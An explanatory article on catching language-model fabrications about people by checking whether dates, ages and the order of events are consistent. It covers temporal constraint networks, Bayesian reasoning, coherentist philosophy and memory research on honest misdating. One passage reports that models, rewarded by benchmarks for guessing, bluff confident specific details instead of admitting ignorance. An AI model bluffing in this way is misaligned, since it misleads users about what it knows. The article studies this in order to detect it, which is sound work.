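# Using internal temporal and biographical consistency to catch model fabrications

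## Fabrication, timelines and checking without outside facts

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, sometimes state as fact things that never happened. Researchers mostly call these statements hallucinations. Many are about people, such as accounts of a career, a childhood incident or the history of a family firm. These accounts include dates, ages and an order of events, which must be consistent with each other if the account is true. Historians, editors and cross-examining lawyers have long checked stories for this consistency, and anyone can check a model's output the same way without outside records.

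Take this invented life of an invented doctor:

> Margaret Ellery was born in Hull in 1921. She qualified as a doctor in 1938 and opened a practice in Whitby the following year. Her son Thomas was born in 1947. She retired in 1986, at the age of 71, and died in 1994.

Somebody born in 1921 turns 65 in 1986, so Ellery cannot have retired that year at 71. A reader can catch this error by subtraction alone. The year 1938 is also odd, since it makes her a qualified doctor at 16 or 17, but a reader has to know roughly how long medical training takes to object to that. Both problems disappear if she was born in 1915, so the dates show that something in the paragraph is false but not which detail. They also don't show that Ellery is invented, although she is, because a typing error in a true biography could produce the same inconsistencies.

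### How a model comes to invent a life

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Training on a very large body of text enables it to compute how probable each possible next token is. The program picks a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation. This process doesn't look up facts unless the developer has attached a search tool. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (Cossio, 2025) points out that factual accuracy is not an explicit goal of the process. The output is accurate when the true continuation also happens to be a probable one. After "Margaret Ellery was born in", some English town is a probable continuation whether or not Margaret Ellery ever existed.

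An experiment with artificial biographies shows where the fluency comes from. In *How do language models learn facts?*, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) trained small models on made-up people, each with a unique name and six attributes: birth date, birthplace, university, subject, employer and present location. The models first learned what such values look like in general. Progress then stalled for a time nearly proportional to the number of people in the data, and only afterwards did the models learn which value belonged to which person. As soon as they began to get individuals right, they also began to give confident wrong details for people who weren't in the training data. They were less confident about these people than about those in the training data, but still too confident. The experiment is seriously limited as evidence about timelines because Zucchet and colleagues made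 sure that no attribute followed from another, so it can't show whether an invented birth date would agree with an invented graduation date.

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) give a statistical reason to expect models to invent facts even when their training text contains no errors. A birthday follows no pattern, so a model cannot work it out from other facts. They argue that if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, the model should be expected to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong after pretraining. Drawing on earlier work, *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) reports that facts that are rare or stated inconsistently across texts are at particular risk, because a false continuation may then be more probable than the true one.

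Later training could teach a model to say "I don't know". But most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so guessing is always the better strategy. Kalai and colleagues add that bluffs tend to be specific, such as "September 30" when "sometime in autumn" would be more honest. This specificity should help anyone checking a timeline, because vague dates rarely contradict each other.

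Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) identifies part of the mechanism behind fabrication in one of the company's own models, Claude 3.5 Haiku. A circuit that is on by default makes the model answer that it lacks information, and familiar names switch that circuit off. When the researchers artificially activated the "known answer" signals for Michael Batkin, a name unfamiliar to the model, it stated quite consistently that he plays chess. The same error can occur naturally when a person's name is familiar to the model but nothing else about them is, as seems to be the case for minor authors and local politicians.

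Some leading models now guess much less. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026), a benchmark of factual questions, measures how often a model gives a wrong answer, rather than a partial one or none, on the questions it fails to answer correctly. Google's Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest rate, 4%, followed by Gemini 4 Carbon at 11%. These questions have definite answers, though, and a request for a whole life story leaves more room for invention. The researcher Martin Monperrus compared what models state about him. GPT-5.1 produced two incorrect facts and Claude Opus 4.5 produced none, while a Qwen model replied that no widely recognised figure had that name.

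### Fabrication and its neighbours

A fabrication is content that a model presents as fact without any basis in its sources or in events. Researchers use less consistent terms and definitions. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (Kim, Gal and colleagues, 2026) audited papers with "hallucination" in the title and found that only 35% defined it as a confident or plausible error. It also cites a study in which about 40% of researchers preferred the word "fabrication".

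Fabrication is closest to ordinary error. *HALoGEN* (Ravichander, Ghela et al., 2025) separates the two by searching the text that models trained on. In some cases, the training text contained the correct fact and the model still got it wrong. When models named the wrong university for a US senator, for instance, the right one was often in the training text. In other cases, the training text itself contained the wrong fact, or the model took a fact out of context. The paper calls an error a fabrication only when the training text contained neither the correct fact nor the incorrect one. This distinction is sound, but it requires access to the training text. For a reader who has only the output, Ellery's 1921 could be either an ordinary error or a fabrication.

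*Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?* (2026) follows an earlier classification in treating outdated knowledge as a separate cause of error from missing facts and failed reasoning. For example, a model whose training text ends in 2024 may name an official who left office in 2025. The claim was true when it was written, and the dates in an outdated account can still be consistent with each other.

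Requested fiction is not fabrication, because nobody presents it as fact. *HAD* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) explicitly excludes creative fiction from its definition. If a character in a commissioned short story ages twelve years in a decade, the story has a flaw, but the reader has not been deceived. Tests on stories can therefore show how well a checker finds contradictions, but not how often fabrications contain them.

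None of the published definitions requires a fabrication to contradict itself. Xu and colleagues sort errors into eleven types, with contradictions within the output on one branch and invented entities and invented claims about real entities on another. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) defines factual fabrication as text that appears factual but cannot be verified with real-world evidence.

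### The rules that dates obey

A temporal constraint is a rule that dates, ages, durations or the order of events must obey. A timeline check tests whether all the temporal claims in an account can be true together. If they can't, the account contains a contradiction. Temporal constraints hold for quite different reasons.

| Kind | Rule | An account that breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Definitional | Birth comes before death | Born in 1902, died in 1899 |
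| Arithmetic | Age equals date minus birth date | Born in 1921, aged 71 in 1986 |
| Biological | Nobody outlives the human lifespan; parents are old enough to have children | Born in 1790, died in 1931; a mother six years older than her son |
| Institutional | A degree comes before the post that requires it | Hospital surgeon from 1950, medical degree in 1957 |
| Causal | A cause comes before its effect | A prize in 1968 for a novel begun in 1970 |
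| Location | Nobody is in two places at once | In a Lisbon hospital for all of May 1974, lecturing in Toronto on 12 May |

Birth comes before death by definition. The arithmetic rule is equally certain, but it must allow for a one-year difference when an account gives only years. A person born in year *b* is either *y* − *b* or *y* − *b* − 1 years old in year *y*, depending on whether their birthday has passed. Ellery could have been 64 or 65 when she retired, and a checker that accepts only 65 will flag many true biographies.

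The biological limit on lifespan is based on observation, so it can change. Jeanne Calment of Arles, who died in 1997, had the longest verified lifespan, at 122 years and 164 days, and she extended the record every day in her last years. An account of a woman who died at 123 is therefore very suspicious but not impossible. Institutional rules have more exceptions, since universities have appointed professors without doctorates and countries at war have shortened medical courses. Whether two locations conflict depends on how precise the dates are. A person could be in both Paris and Rome in 1962, but if an account puts them in both cities on one day, the checker has to know how long the journey took.

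### Three grades of internal check

An internal check uses only the text, general knowledge or further answers from the model. It does not use external records, which are documents or testimony about the particular person or event.

The strictest grade uses the text alone. Cossio's example is a summary that gives a person's birth year as 1980 and later as 1975. To catch this, a checker needs the meanings of ordinary words and some subtraction. It also has to assume that it has read the account correctly, meaning that both years belong to the same person and neither comes from a quotation the author later rejects. This method works only if the account has enough dates to contradict each other. Cossio's example of a *temporal* error, the claim that Haruki Murakami won the Nobel Prize in Literature in 2016, has only one date, so there is no other date to contradict it.

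Adding general knowledge lets a checker question many more claims, such as a doctor qualifying at 17 or an anachronism (something placed at a time when it could not have existed), like an email sent in 1952. The checker assumes that the background knowledge is correct and that the case is not an exception. This method still depends on outside facts, but they were established earlier. For example, somebody had to examine Calment's records before anyone could use her age as a limit.

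For famous people, there is almost no difference between general knowledge and a record of the person. Ravichander and colleagues compiled 1,500 pairs of notable people whose lifespans do not overlap, such as Friedrich Nietzsche and James Watt, and asked models to describe the famous meeting between them. GPT-4 never accepted the premise, while Alpaca 7B, a much smaller model, accepted it 87% of the time. All the models in that test are now old. Anyone who knows that Watt died in 1819 and Nietzsche was born in 1844 can reject an account of their meeting, even if it contains no dates. Those two years are general knowledge only because the men are famous, whereas the equivalent dates for Margaret Ellery's neighbour would have to come from an external record.

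The remaining grade, the resampling check, compares several answers from the same model and treats disagreement as a warning. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Adam Kalai's birthday, to be given only if known, and got 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. The true date is in autumn. Each answer was a possible birthday, so without outside facts, only comparing them could reveal the problem. The method assumes that invented details vary between attempts while well-learned ones stay the same, so it can miss an error the model makes every time. It also requires access to the model, so a reader with only a printed page can't use it.

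### Counting what a checker finds

To measure a checker, researchers need to know what it should have found, so they often insert the contradictions themselves. These are planted errors. Suppose a pile of biographies contains 40 of them. A checker raises 30 alarms, of which 24 point to a planted error and 6 to nothing. Its precision, the share of alarms that are right, is 24/30, or 0.80. Its recall, the share of the errors present that it finds, is 24/40, or 0.60. The F1 score combines the two as a harmonic mean, which stays close to the lower figure when one of them is poor:

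F1 = 2 × (0.80 × 0.60) / (0.80 + 0.60) ≈ 0.69

Xu and colleagues had GPT-4o plant errors of eleven types in correct texts, then trained a checker to find them. The checker, which has 14 billion parameters and is small by current standards, told altered texts from clean ones 89% of the time. But for the type that includes confused time periods and causes and effects in the wrong order, its F1 score was only 0.27 on a scale from 0 to 1. It often passed these errors as correct, which Xu and colleagues attribute mainly to a lack of background knowledge. A check that relies on general knowledge is therefore limited by what the checker knows.

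Recall also leaves something out, because its denominator counts contradictions and not fabrications. Suppose the 40 contradictions sit in 40 different biographies, and the pile holds 200 biographies, all of them fabricated. The checker then catches 24 of 200, or 12%. The general relation is a product:

share of fabrications caught = share that contain a contradiction × share of those that the checker flags

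Here that is 0.20 × 0.60. Evidence about timeline checks therefore has to cover both how often fabrications contain contradictions and how often checkers find them, because a low rate for either limits the share of fabrications the checks can catch.

There is some reason to worry about the second. Kalai and colleagues also asked three chatbots for the title of Adam Kalai's doctoral dissertation. One placed it at Carnegie Mellon in 2002, another at Harvard in 2005, and the third at MIT in 2007, each with a plausible title. All three titles and years were wrong. Checked on its own, each answer follows every rule in the table above.

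## What a contradiction proves and what consistency leaves open

A reader checks Margaret Ellery's dates by subtracting one year from another until something doesn't fit. *Temporal constraint networks* (Dechter, Meiri and Pearl, 1991) sets out a general version of this procedure as a way for AI programs to reason about time. It works for any number of dates, ages and durations, and always finds a contradiction if there is one.

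### Turning a life into inequalities

The method treats every event as an unknown point in time and every claim as a limit on the gap between two points. If a woman married two to three years after she graduated, the wedding date minus the graduation date is between 2 and 3 years. Calendar dates can be treated the same way, as gaps measured from a fixed zero point. If every claim gives a single range like this, Dechter and colleagues call the set a simple temporal problem. Later papers call the points and limits together a simple temporal network.

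Here is another invented person:

> Colin Ashby was born in March 1950. He entered university at 19 and graduated four years later, in 1971.

Let *Z* be 1 January 1950, and let *B*, *E* and *G* be the times of his birth, university entry and graduation, all measured in months. Someone aged 19 has lived for at least 228 months and less than 240. If "four years later" means at least four full years and less than five, it means at least 48 months and less than 60.

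| Claim | Range in months | The limit that causes trouble |
|---|---|---|
| Born in March 1950 | *B* − *Z* is 2 to 3 | *Z* − *B* ≤ −2 |
| Entered university at 19 | *E* − *B* is 228 to 240 | *B* − *E* ≤ −228 |
| Graduated four years later | *G* − *E* is 48 to 60 | *E* − *G* ≤ −48 |
| Graduated in 1971 | *G* − *Z* is 252 to 264 | *G* − *Z* ≤ 264 |

The method needs every limit in the "at most" form, and rewriting lower limits this way produces the minus signs in the last column. For example, "birth is at least 2 months after the zero point" becomes "the zero point minus birth is at most −2".

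Ashby turned 19 in March 1969 at the earliest. Four years later is March 1973, but in the text he graduates by the end of 1971.

To find this mechanically, a program draws a dot for each event and an arrow for each limit. A limit of the form *Y* − *X* ≤ *w* becomes an arrow from *X* to *Y* with the number *w* on it. In Ashby's case four of the arrows form a loop, from *Z* to *G* (264), to *E* (−48), to *B* (−228) and back to *Z* (−2). Adding up the four inequalities gives

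(*G* − *Z*) + (*E* − *G*) + (*B* − *E*) + (*Z* − *B*) ≤ 264 − 48 − 228 − 2

Everything on the left cancels, leaving 0 ≤ −14, which no choice of dates can make true. Any loop whose numbers add up to less than zero, called a negative cycle, leads to the same kind of contradiction.

The converse also holds, which makes the method complete. Dechter and colleagues give a short proof of the theorem, which they credit to earlier work, that a set of limits is consistent exactly when its graph has no negative cycle. If there is no negative cycle, each event has a shortest route from the zero point, meaning the route whose numbers have the smallest total. (With a negative cycle there would be no shortest route, because every further trip round the loop would lower the total.) We can use the length of that shortest route as the event's date. For any arrow from *X* to *Y* with the number *w*, the shortest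 route to *Y* cannot be longer than the shortest route to *X* plus *w*. So the date of *Y* minus the date of *X* is at most *w*, as the limit requires. Since this holds for every arrow, the dates form a timeline that satisfies every claim.

The computation is fast. *Models and algorithms for simple disjunctive temporal problems* (2023) names Bellman–Ford, a textbook algorithm for shortest routes, as one of the simplest ways to look for negative cycles. *On Restricted Disjunctive Temporal Problems* (2018) describes a standard algorithm that returns either a workable schedule or a negative cycle as proof that none exists. Its running time grows with the number of events multiplied by the number of limits. A biography with 50 events and 200 limits would take on the order of 10,000 elementary steps, which a computer does almost instantly.

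### Which claim is false

The negative cycle proves that the four claims about Ashby can't all be true. It doesn't identify the false one, because dropping any of them makes the other three consistent:

- Without the birth date, he could have been born between 1946 and 1948.
- Without the age at entry, he could have entered university at 15, 16 or 17.
- Without the length of the course, he could have finished in under three years.
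- Without the year of graduation, he could have graduated between March 1973 and March 1975.

Liffiton, Moffitt and colleagues call such a group a minimally unsatisfiable subset in *Identifying Conflicts in Overconstrained Temporal Problems* (2005). The constraints in it conflict, and removing any one ends the conflict. Their program lists every such subset in a problem, since an account may contain several.

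Overlapping conflicts look more informative because they can point to a single error, but that inference assumes that most of the account is right. One of Liffiton and colleagues' examples has four constraints and two conflicts, and one constraint belongs to both conflicts, so dropping it resolves both. Similarly, a different year of birth would resolve both problems in Ellery's biography, while keeping 1921 would require changing at least two other details. If Ellery were a real doctor, an editor could reasonably suspect that 1921 was a misprint, because one misprint is more likely than two. But Ellery never existed, so there is no correct year of birth to recover, and replacing 1921 with 1915 would only make the fabrication harder to detect.

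The size of the negative total also helps show whether rounding could explain the contradiction. Claims about time are often rounded, and Yu, Williams and colleagues (2017), in *Resolving Over-Constrained Temporal Problems with Uncertainty through Conflict-Directed Relaxation*, repair conflicts by loosening limits slightly instead of dropping claims. In their example, an underwater vehicle has three hours for a survey that takes longer. Their program suggests cutting one stop from 45 minutes to 39 and extending the mission by five minutes. Ashby's story would need another 14 months to be possible. A university course that runs from October of one year to June four calendar years later lasts about 45 months instead of 48, so it is reasonable to allow three months for that, but 11 are still missing. Rounding is therefore a poor explanation for this contradiction, although it would be a good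 one for a gap of two months.

### The same story with a different year

Now suppose the text has Ashby graduating in 1973. The limit on the arrow from *Z* to *G* rises from 264 to 288, and the loop adds up to +10. No other loop is negative, so the algorithm returns dates that fit. At the earliest, he was born on 1 March 1950, started university on 1 March 1969 and graduated on 1 March 1973. At the latest, he was born at the end of March, started at the end of December 1969 and graduated at the end of December 1973.

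He is still invented, but his story could now have happened. So could many others. If you add seven years to every calendar date in the paragraph, it still passes the consistency check because the ages and durations stay the same. Philosophers call this the alternative systems objection, that for every coherent set of beliefs there are conceivably others that are just as coherent and incompatible with it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification* describes it as one of the standard problems for anyone who treats coherence as a sign of truth.

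Real events happened at particular times, so true claims about them can't contradict each other. If claims do contradict each other, at least one is false, assuming that the checker has read the text correctly and that any general rules it used are right. Consistency, however, doesn't guarantee that any of the claims are true. Bertrand Russell's *Truth and Falsehood* (1912) defines two propositions as incoherent when at least one must be false, and coherent when both *may* be true. Russell adds that a novelist with enough imagination might invent a past for the world that fits everything we know but is quite different from the real one.

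His example of a false belief is that Charles I died in his bed. The belief is false because Charles was executed in 1649, and examining the belief alone would not reveal that. A biography that had the king die in bed on the day of his execution, with the right age and length of reign, would pass a timeline check.

Russell later wrote more bluntly, in *The Analysis of Mind*, that a consistent fairy tale is different from truth, however elaborate it is. Olsson (2002), in *What Is the Problem of Coherence and Truth?*, remarks that a well-composed novel may be highly coherent, "perhaps far more so than reality itself".

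### Accounts that give a check little to work on

A negative cycle is a loop, so an account can contradict itself only if its claims form a loop. Suppose a text gives a birth date, then an age at marriage, then the number of years from the wedding to the first child. Each claim connects one new event to an earlier one, so a reader can place the events on a timeline one at a time, each within its stated range, and no later claim will conflict with them. The text passes a consistency check whatever its numbers are, unless the check adds a further rule.

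The text can be tested only when it connects the same events in two ways. Ashby's story does this once. The birth date, the age and the length of the course imply a graduation year, which the text also states. Dropping any one of these claims restored consistency because it removed the only check.

General knowledge can add an arrow that closes a loop the text leaves open. Ellery's birth in 1921 and her medical qualification in 1938 don't conflict on the text alone. If we assume that nobody qualifies before about 22, we can add an arrow between the two events, and the loop then totals −4 years. Rules about lifespans and parents' ages add arrows in the same way.

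Vagueness, by contrast, leaves the loops in place and makes their totals larger. If Ashby's story said he graduated "in the early 1970s", and a checker took this to include 1973, the story would pass with ten months to spare. It would also pass if it said he graduated in 1971 but was born "around 1950", provided the checker took this to include 1948. A writer who uses phrases like "as a young man" and "some years later" is very hard to catch by arithmetic.

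An account is also harder to contradict when it is ambiguous or allows alternatives. Dechter and colleagues begin with a puzzle about two commuters. John gets to work by car in 30 to 40 minutes or by bus in at least 60. Fred gets there by car in 20 to 30 minutes or in a carpool in 40 to 50. Today John left home between 7:10 and 7:20, Fred arrived at work between 8:00 and 8:10, and John arrived 10 to 20 minutes after Fred left home. Of the four combinations of transport, John taking the bus and Fred the carpool is impossible. John would have arrived at 8:10 at the earliest, but Fred must have left home by 7:30, so John must have arrived by 7:50. If John drove and Fred took the carpool, the times fit, and one possible combination is enough to make the story consistent.

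In a long paragraph, an ambiguous phrase like "four years later" might count from any of several events. The account contradicts itself only if it is inconsistent under every combination of readings, and each phrase with two readings doubles the number of combinations to test.

### How much a flag or a pass is worth

A contradiction doesn't prove that an account is a fabrication. People misremember dates and checkers misread sentences, so some true accounts will be flagged too. An account is "true" here if it is about real events, even if it gets a date wrong. Bayes' rule gives the probability that a flagged account is a fabrication, using three numbers: the share of all accounts that are fabrications, the share of fabricated accounts that the checker flags, and the share of true accounts that it flags. Suppose, for illustration, that 20% of the accounts in a collection are fabrications,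 and that a checker flags 15% of the fabricated accounts and 3% of the true ones.

Out of 1,000 accounts, 200 are fabrications and the checker flags 30 of them. It also flags 24 of the 800 true accounts. The probability that a flagged account is a fabrication is then

30 / (30 + 24) ≈ 56%

The checker passes the other 170 fabrications and 776 true accounts, so the probability that an account is a fabrication after it has passed is

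170 / (170 + 776) ≈ 18%

A flag therefore raises the probability of fabrication from 20% to 56%, because the check flags fabrications five times as often as true accounts (15% against 3%). A pass lowers it only to 18%, because both kinds of account usually pass (85% against 97%).

These results depend heavily on the assumptions. If the checker flagged 10% of true accounts instead of 3%, a flag would mean only a 27% probability of fabrication. If instead fabrications made up 2% of the collection, a flag would mean about a 9% probability. A pass would be reassuring only if the checker flagged most fabrications. If it flagged 80% of them, a pass would lower the probability of fabrication to about 5%, but it could flag that many only if at least 80% of fabrications contained a contradiction.

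### Whether a long and consistent account is probably true

Somebody could reply that 18% is too pessimistic for a long account. Twenty exact dates in a life story could conflict in many ways, so if none of them do, the story seems unlikely to be invented.

Consistency across a long account would be good evidence against fabrication if the inventor were careless. Suppose that twenty pairs of details in a fabricated life have to agree, and that each pair independently has a 5% chance of clashing. Only 36% of such fabrications would pass (0.95^20). If 97% of true accounts passed, a pass would lower the probability of fabrication from 20% to about 8%. But an inventor who keeps track of earlier dates might get only one pair in a thousand wrong. Then 98% of fabrications would pass, slightly more than the true accounts, and a pass would very slightly raise the probability of fabrication. The strength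 of the evidence therefore depends on how the inventor works, and length alone doesn't help. A language model can keep track of earlier dates because, when it produces a year of graduation, the year of birth is already in the text it is continuing.

Coherentists defend a more ambitious form of the reply. They hold that beliefs are justified because they fit together, and their favourite analogy is a court where several weak testimonies add up to a strong case. C. I. Lewis gave the classic version in 1946, with "relatively unreliable witnesses who independently tell the same story". Each witness may deserve little trust, but a false witness could have told any of a great many stories, so if several tell the same one, the best explanation is that it is true.

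The arithmetic supports Lewis. Roche, in *Coherentism, Truth, and Witness Agreement* (2010), imagines a crime with ten suspects, including Smith, each with an initial 10% probability of being the criminal. Suppose each witness names the criminal 30% of the time and otherwise picks one of the other nine suspects at random. The table shows the probability that Smith did it after one, two or three witnesses name him, and how this changes with less reliable witnesses or with witnesses who copy.

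| The witnesses | One names Smith | Two do | Three do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent, right 30% of the time | 30% | 62% | 86% |
| Independent, right 15% of the time | 15% | 22% | 31% |
| Independent, right 10% of the time (pure chance) | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| First right 30% of the time, the others repeat the first | 30% | 30% | 30% |

In the top row, three people together provide strong evidence, even though each is usually wrong. The bottom row applies to a life story because all the story's claims come from one source.

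Olsson defines reports as independent if each is directly influenced only by the fact it is about, and not by the other reports or by other facts. Two witnesses who never met can meet this requirement even though their statements tend to agree, since the facts themselves may be connected. Ashby's year of graduation doesn't meet it, because whoever invented him chose 1973 to fit the 1950, 19 and 4 already on the page. The numbers agree because of the inventor's arithmetic, and they would agree whatever had happened at any university in 1973.

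In a passage that Olsson quotes, Lewis himself excludes a set of claims "fabricated out of whole cloth, the way a novelist writes a novel". If agreement among such claims counted as evidence, he points out, unreliable witnesses would help establish the truth by meeting beforehand to align their stories.

Independence isn't enough either. Olsson proved, in the standard framework of probability, that if independent reports have no credibility individually, their agreement adds none. A report that leaves the probability of a claim unchanged is equally likely whether the claim is true or false. The likelihoods of independent reports multiply, so two such reports together are also equally likely either way, and the probability still doesn't change. The third row of the table is an example. This contradicts the philosopher Laurence BonJour, who argued in 1985 that agreement among really independent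 witnesses can establish what they say even when no single report deserves any belief. As the Stanford Encyclopedia explains, Roche defends BonJour by interpreting a report without credibility as one that puts the claim at 50%, whatever its probability was before. With ten suspects, though, a witness who raises the probability that Smith did it from 10% to 50% has provided a great deal of evidence.

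The first two rows of the table also show that a story's coherence doesn't determine its probability. Three agreeing reports give a probability of 86% in one case and 31% in the other, and only the reliability of the witnesses differs. Olsson makes this objection to Lewis, who thought that agreement could produce near-certainty even if nobody knew how reliable the reports were to begin with. Similarly, a reader who doesn't know where a printed life story came from can't judge its probability from its coherence alone.

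Adding a claim to a story can also make it more coherent but less likely to be true as a whole, as the philosophers Peter Klein and Ted Warfield pointed out in 1994. In their example, a detective has good evidence that a Mr Dunnit committed a murder, but a credible witness saw him two hundred miles away at the time. The detective then learns that Dunnit has an identical twin. The story is now much more coherent, but it contains one more claim that could be false. A fabricator can add as many such explanations as a story needs. For example, a writer could make Ashby's biography consistent by changing "four years later" to "two years later" and explaining that he had gone straight into the third year of the course.

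Luc Bovens and Olsson replied to Klein and Warfield that the comparison should take account of the reports as well as the claims. Learning about the twin from a separate informant can make the larger story more probable than the smaller one was. This is a fair reply for a detective with several informants, but it doesn't apply to Ashby's biography, where the same writer would supply both the dates and their explanation.

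Later results cast doubt on coherence as a guide to truth even among good witnesses. Bovens and Stephan Hartmann found pairs of stories, each made up of three claims, where which story is more probable depends on how reliable the witnesses are. A measure of coherence depends only on the content of the stories, so it ranks them the same way at every level of reliability and must sometimes be wrong. Olsson proved a similar theorem. Both results assume independent and partly reliable witnesses, the conditions most favourable to coherence.

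Some philosophers doubt that the theorems settle the question. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, Michael Huemer objects that they define independence badly, and Ted Poston argues that the trouble comes from expressing coherence in terms of probability at all. Staffan Angere found in computer simulations that, by almost all the established measures of coherence, the more coherent set of claims is usually also the more probable one. Coherence may be a decent rule of thumb for someone weighing many separate pieces of information, but none of this justifies treating sentences that one writer fitted together as independent evidence.

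Some consistent biographies deserve the confidence that Lewis describes. If a biographer took Ashby's birth date from a civil register, his university entry date from an admissions book and his graduation date from a newspaper, the agreement between three separate institutions' records would be good evidence. But the finished paragraph could match the invented one word for word, so a reader would have to check those external records to tell the two apart.

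## Date errors and contradictions in true accounts by people

The Bayes calculation used an invented figure of 3% for the share of true accounts that a checker flags. Psychologists have measured how often honest people misdate events and contradict themselves, which gives some idea of how realistic that figure is.

Much of this research concerns asylum claims, where officials often have little to judge except the applicant's own story. According to *Untested assumptions*, a review of psychological research on credibility, Granhag and colleagues found that the most common rule of thumb at the Swedish Migration Board was to look for contradictions between accounts given on different occasions. *Just Tell Us What Happened To You* (Herlihy, Jobson and Turner, 2012) quotes a British decision that rests on a timeline check. The applicant had described staying at a friend's house until 30 October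 1995, when a phone call brought news that the Nigerian writer Ken Saro-Wiwa had been sentenced. The court sentenced him on 31 October, and the Secretary of State held that the discrepancy cast doubt on the claim. The date in the applicant's account must be wrong, but a one-day error is evidence of lying only if honest people rarely make one.

### How people date events

People know a few dates by heart, such as the years in which they left school, married or had children. They work out most others from clues. Evans Cameron (2010), in *Refugee Status Determination and the Limits of Memory*, reviews decades of experiments on how well this works:

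| What people had to date | Time since the event | Size of the error |
|---|---|---|
| An illness from their own health diary | Up to 3 months | More than two weeks, half of the time |
| A killing they had witnessed | 4 to 5 months | 10 of 13 witnesses got the month wrong |
| A local earthquake | 9 months | About two months on average |
| Important public events | Up to 5 years | 11 months on average |
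| Their own arrival in a concentration camp | Decades | Six months for several survivors |

Evans Cameron is a refugee lawyer arguing that tribunals expect too much of memory, and the review concentrates on failures. But in a Vietnamese household survey, *Investigating the effect of recall period on estimates of inpatient out-of-pocket expenditure*, people gave the correct month for 70% of the hospital payments they reported. Exact dates are much harder to recall. In *If My Memory Serves Me Well*, a researcher who tested their own memory over 24 years gave the right day for slightly over 2% of events. The researcher seems to have dated the rest using anchor points and some memory of the order of events.

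Survey designers use such anchor points, or landmarks, deliberately. Evans Cameron describes a survey that asked people whether anyone had attacked them in the last six months, and 28% of those who reported an assault got its date wrong. In their 1983 paper, "Since the eruption of Mt. St. Helens, has anyone beaten you up?", the researchers got more accurate answers by asking about the time since a memorable event instead.

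People misjudge what happened in "the last six months" partly because of telescoping, the tendency to date events too close to the present. *Telescoping is not time compression* (1989) explains how it can arise even if people are as likely to guess too early as too late. People may mistakenly include an event from seven months ago, but they can't include next month's events, which haven't happened yet. Errors also grow with an event's age. When psychologists dated academic talks from the previous two years, their errors grew by 0.4 days for each day that had passed. At that rate, an extra year adds nearly five months. *Memory for time* (2006) found that the direction of the error also depends on the event's age, with people dating remote news events much too late and recent ones slightly too early.

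People also give more precise dates than they remember. In *The texture of narrative dilemmas*, professionals who work with asylum seekers in Britain describe clients who named the month of their escape and later changed it, because they could recall only the season. People can also remember a long period as a short one. *Associations between memory loss and trauma in US asylum seekers* describes a 75-year-old Congolese woman who ran traumatic events together as if they had all happened within a few months, although her affidavit put them in separate episodes over several years.

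### From a wrong date to a contradiction

True claims can't contradict each other, so memory errors can cause false alarms only in accounts that contain a wrong date. The share of true accounts with a wrong date is therefore an upper limit on the share falsely flagged because of memory errors. This limit is high. If people get 30% of months wrong, as in the Vietnamese survey, and the errors are independent, then 83% of accounts that give the month of five events contain at least one error (1 − 0.7^5).

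The real rate of false alarms must be far lower, because most wrong dates don't conflict with anything else in the account. One of the camp survivors remembered arriving in late autumn, "so it must have been November or December", but had actually arrived in July. A check for contradictions would find nothing wrong, because the survivor inferred the month from the season. Anyone who dates events by landmarks can make similarly consistent errors, because if the landmark is off by two years, everything dated from it moves too.

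People are more likely to contradict themselves when they combine a guessed date with facts they know by heart. Suppose a woman born in 1950 correctly remembers that she was 30 when an earthquake damaged her house, but misdates the earthquake to 1982 instead of 1980. She would have been at least 31 in 1982, so her account contradicts itself even though the earthquake did damage her house.

The size of an error also matters. A two-month error rarely shows in a life story that gives only years. Colin Ashby's story was 14 months short, more than the average error for public events in the table, and the discrepancy involved his birth and education, which people tend to date well. A contradiction between such dates is more suspicious than one between the dates of two illnesses.

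Evans Cameron describes a woman who told a Canadian tribunal that she had one child, but couldn't give his age or date of birth and was inconsistent about when she had married. The tribunal concluded that the son didn't exist. Evans Cameron suggests instead that she had had little use for calendar dates, since she came from a rural background and had little schooling.

### Telling the same story twice

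Researchers have compared two accounts by the same person more often than they have looked for contradictions within one. The best-known study of refugees is *Discrepancies in autobiographical memories* (Herlihy, Scragg and Turner, 2002). The researchers interviewed 27 Kosovans and 12 Bosnians in England twice, 3 to 32 weeks apart. All of them had already received permission to stay under a United Nations programme without having to tell their stories, so they had no obvious reason to invent anything. Each person described one traumatic event and one other event, and at both interviews answered the same 15 questions about each, including when it happened.

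Every participant changed some details between interviews. The number of discrepancies averaged 32% of the number of details in the first interview and ranged from 1% to 65%. People changed peripheral details more than those they considered central to the event. One man first said that the military police had "slapped around" his group and later that the police had beaten them badly. Among people with severe post-traumatic stress, longer gaps between interviews were associated with more discrepancies (a correlation of 0.70), while the others showed no such pattern. Herlihy and colleagues hadn't predicted this difference and warn that it could be due to chance.

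The 32% discrepancy rate counts new information as well as contradictions, so a refugee who remembered an extra detail at the second interview scored as less consistent. It also covers every kind of detail, with no separate figure for dates.

In a study by Temler, Barnier and colleagues (2020), *Contamination or Natural Variation?*, Australian students wrote accounts of four events from their own lives, such as a first date or an 18th birthday, and wrote them again a week later. In between, an actor posing as another participant summarised the students' stories to them and altered a detail in two of the four. Twenty percent of the students adopted an altered detail, but 62.5% contradicted themselves on details the actor had not altered. Some of these contradictions were about time: 2 am became 3 am, Thursday became Saturday, and one student reversed the order of a restaurant visit and a cinema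 trip.

The rate is lower per story. The 48 students in this part of the analysis made 58 such contradictions in 192 retold events, so at least 134 of the retellings (about 70%) contained none. All the students added and left out details, but a timeline check would flag these changes only if the new details conflicted with the old ones.

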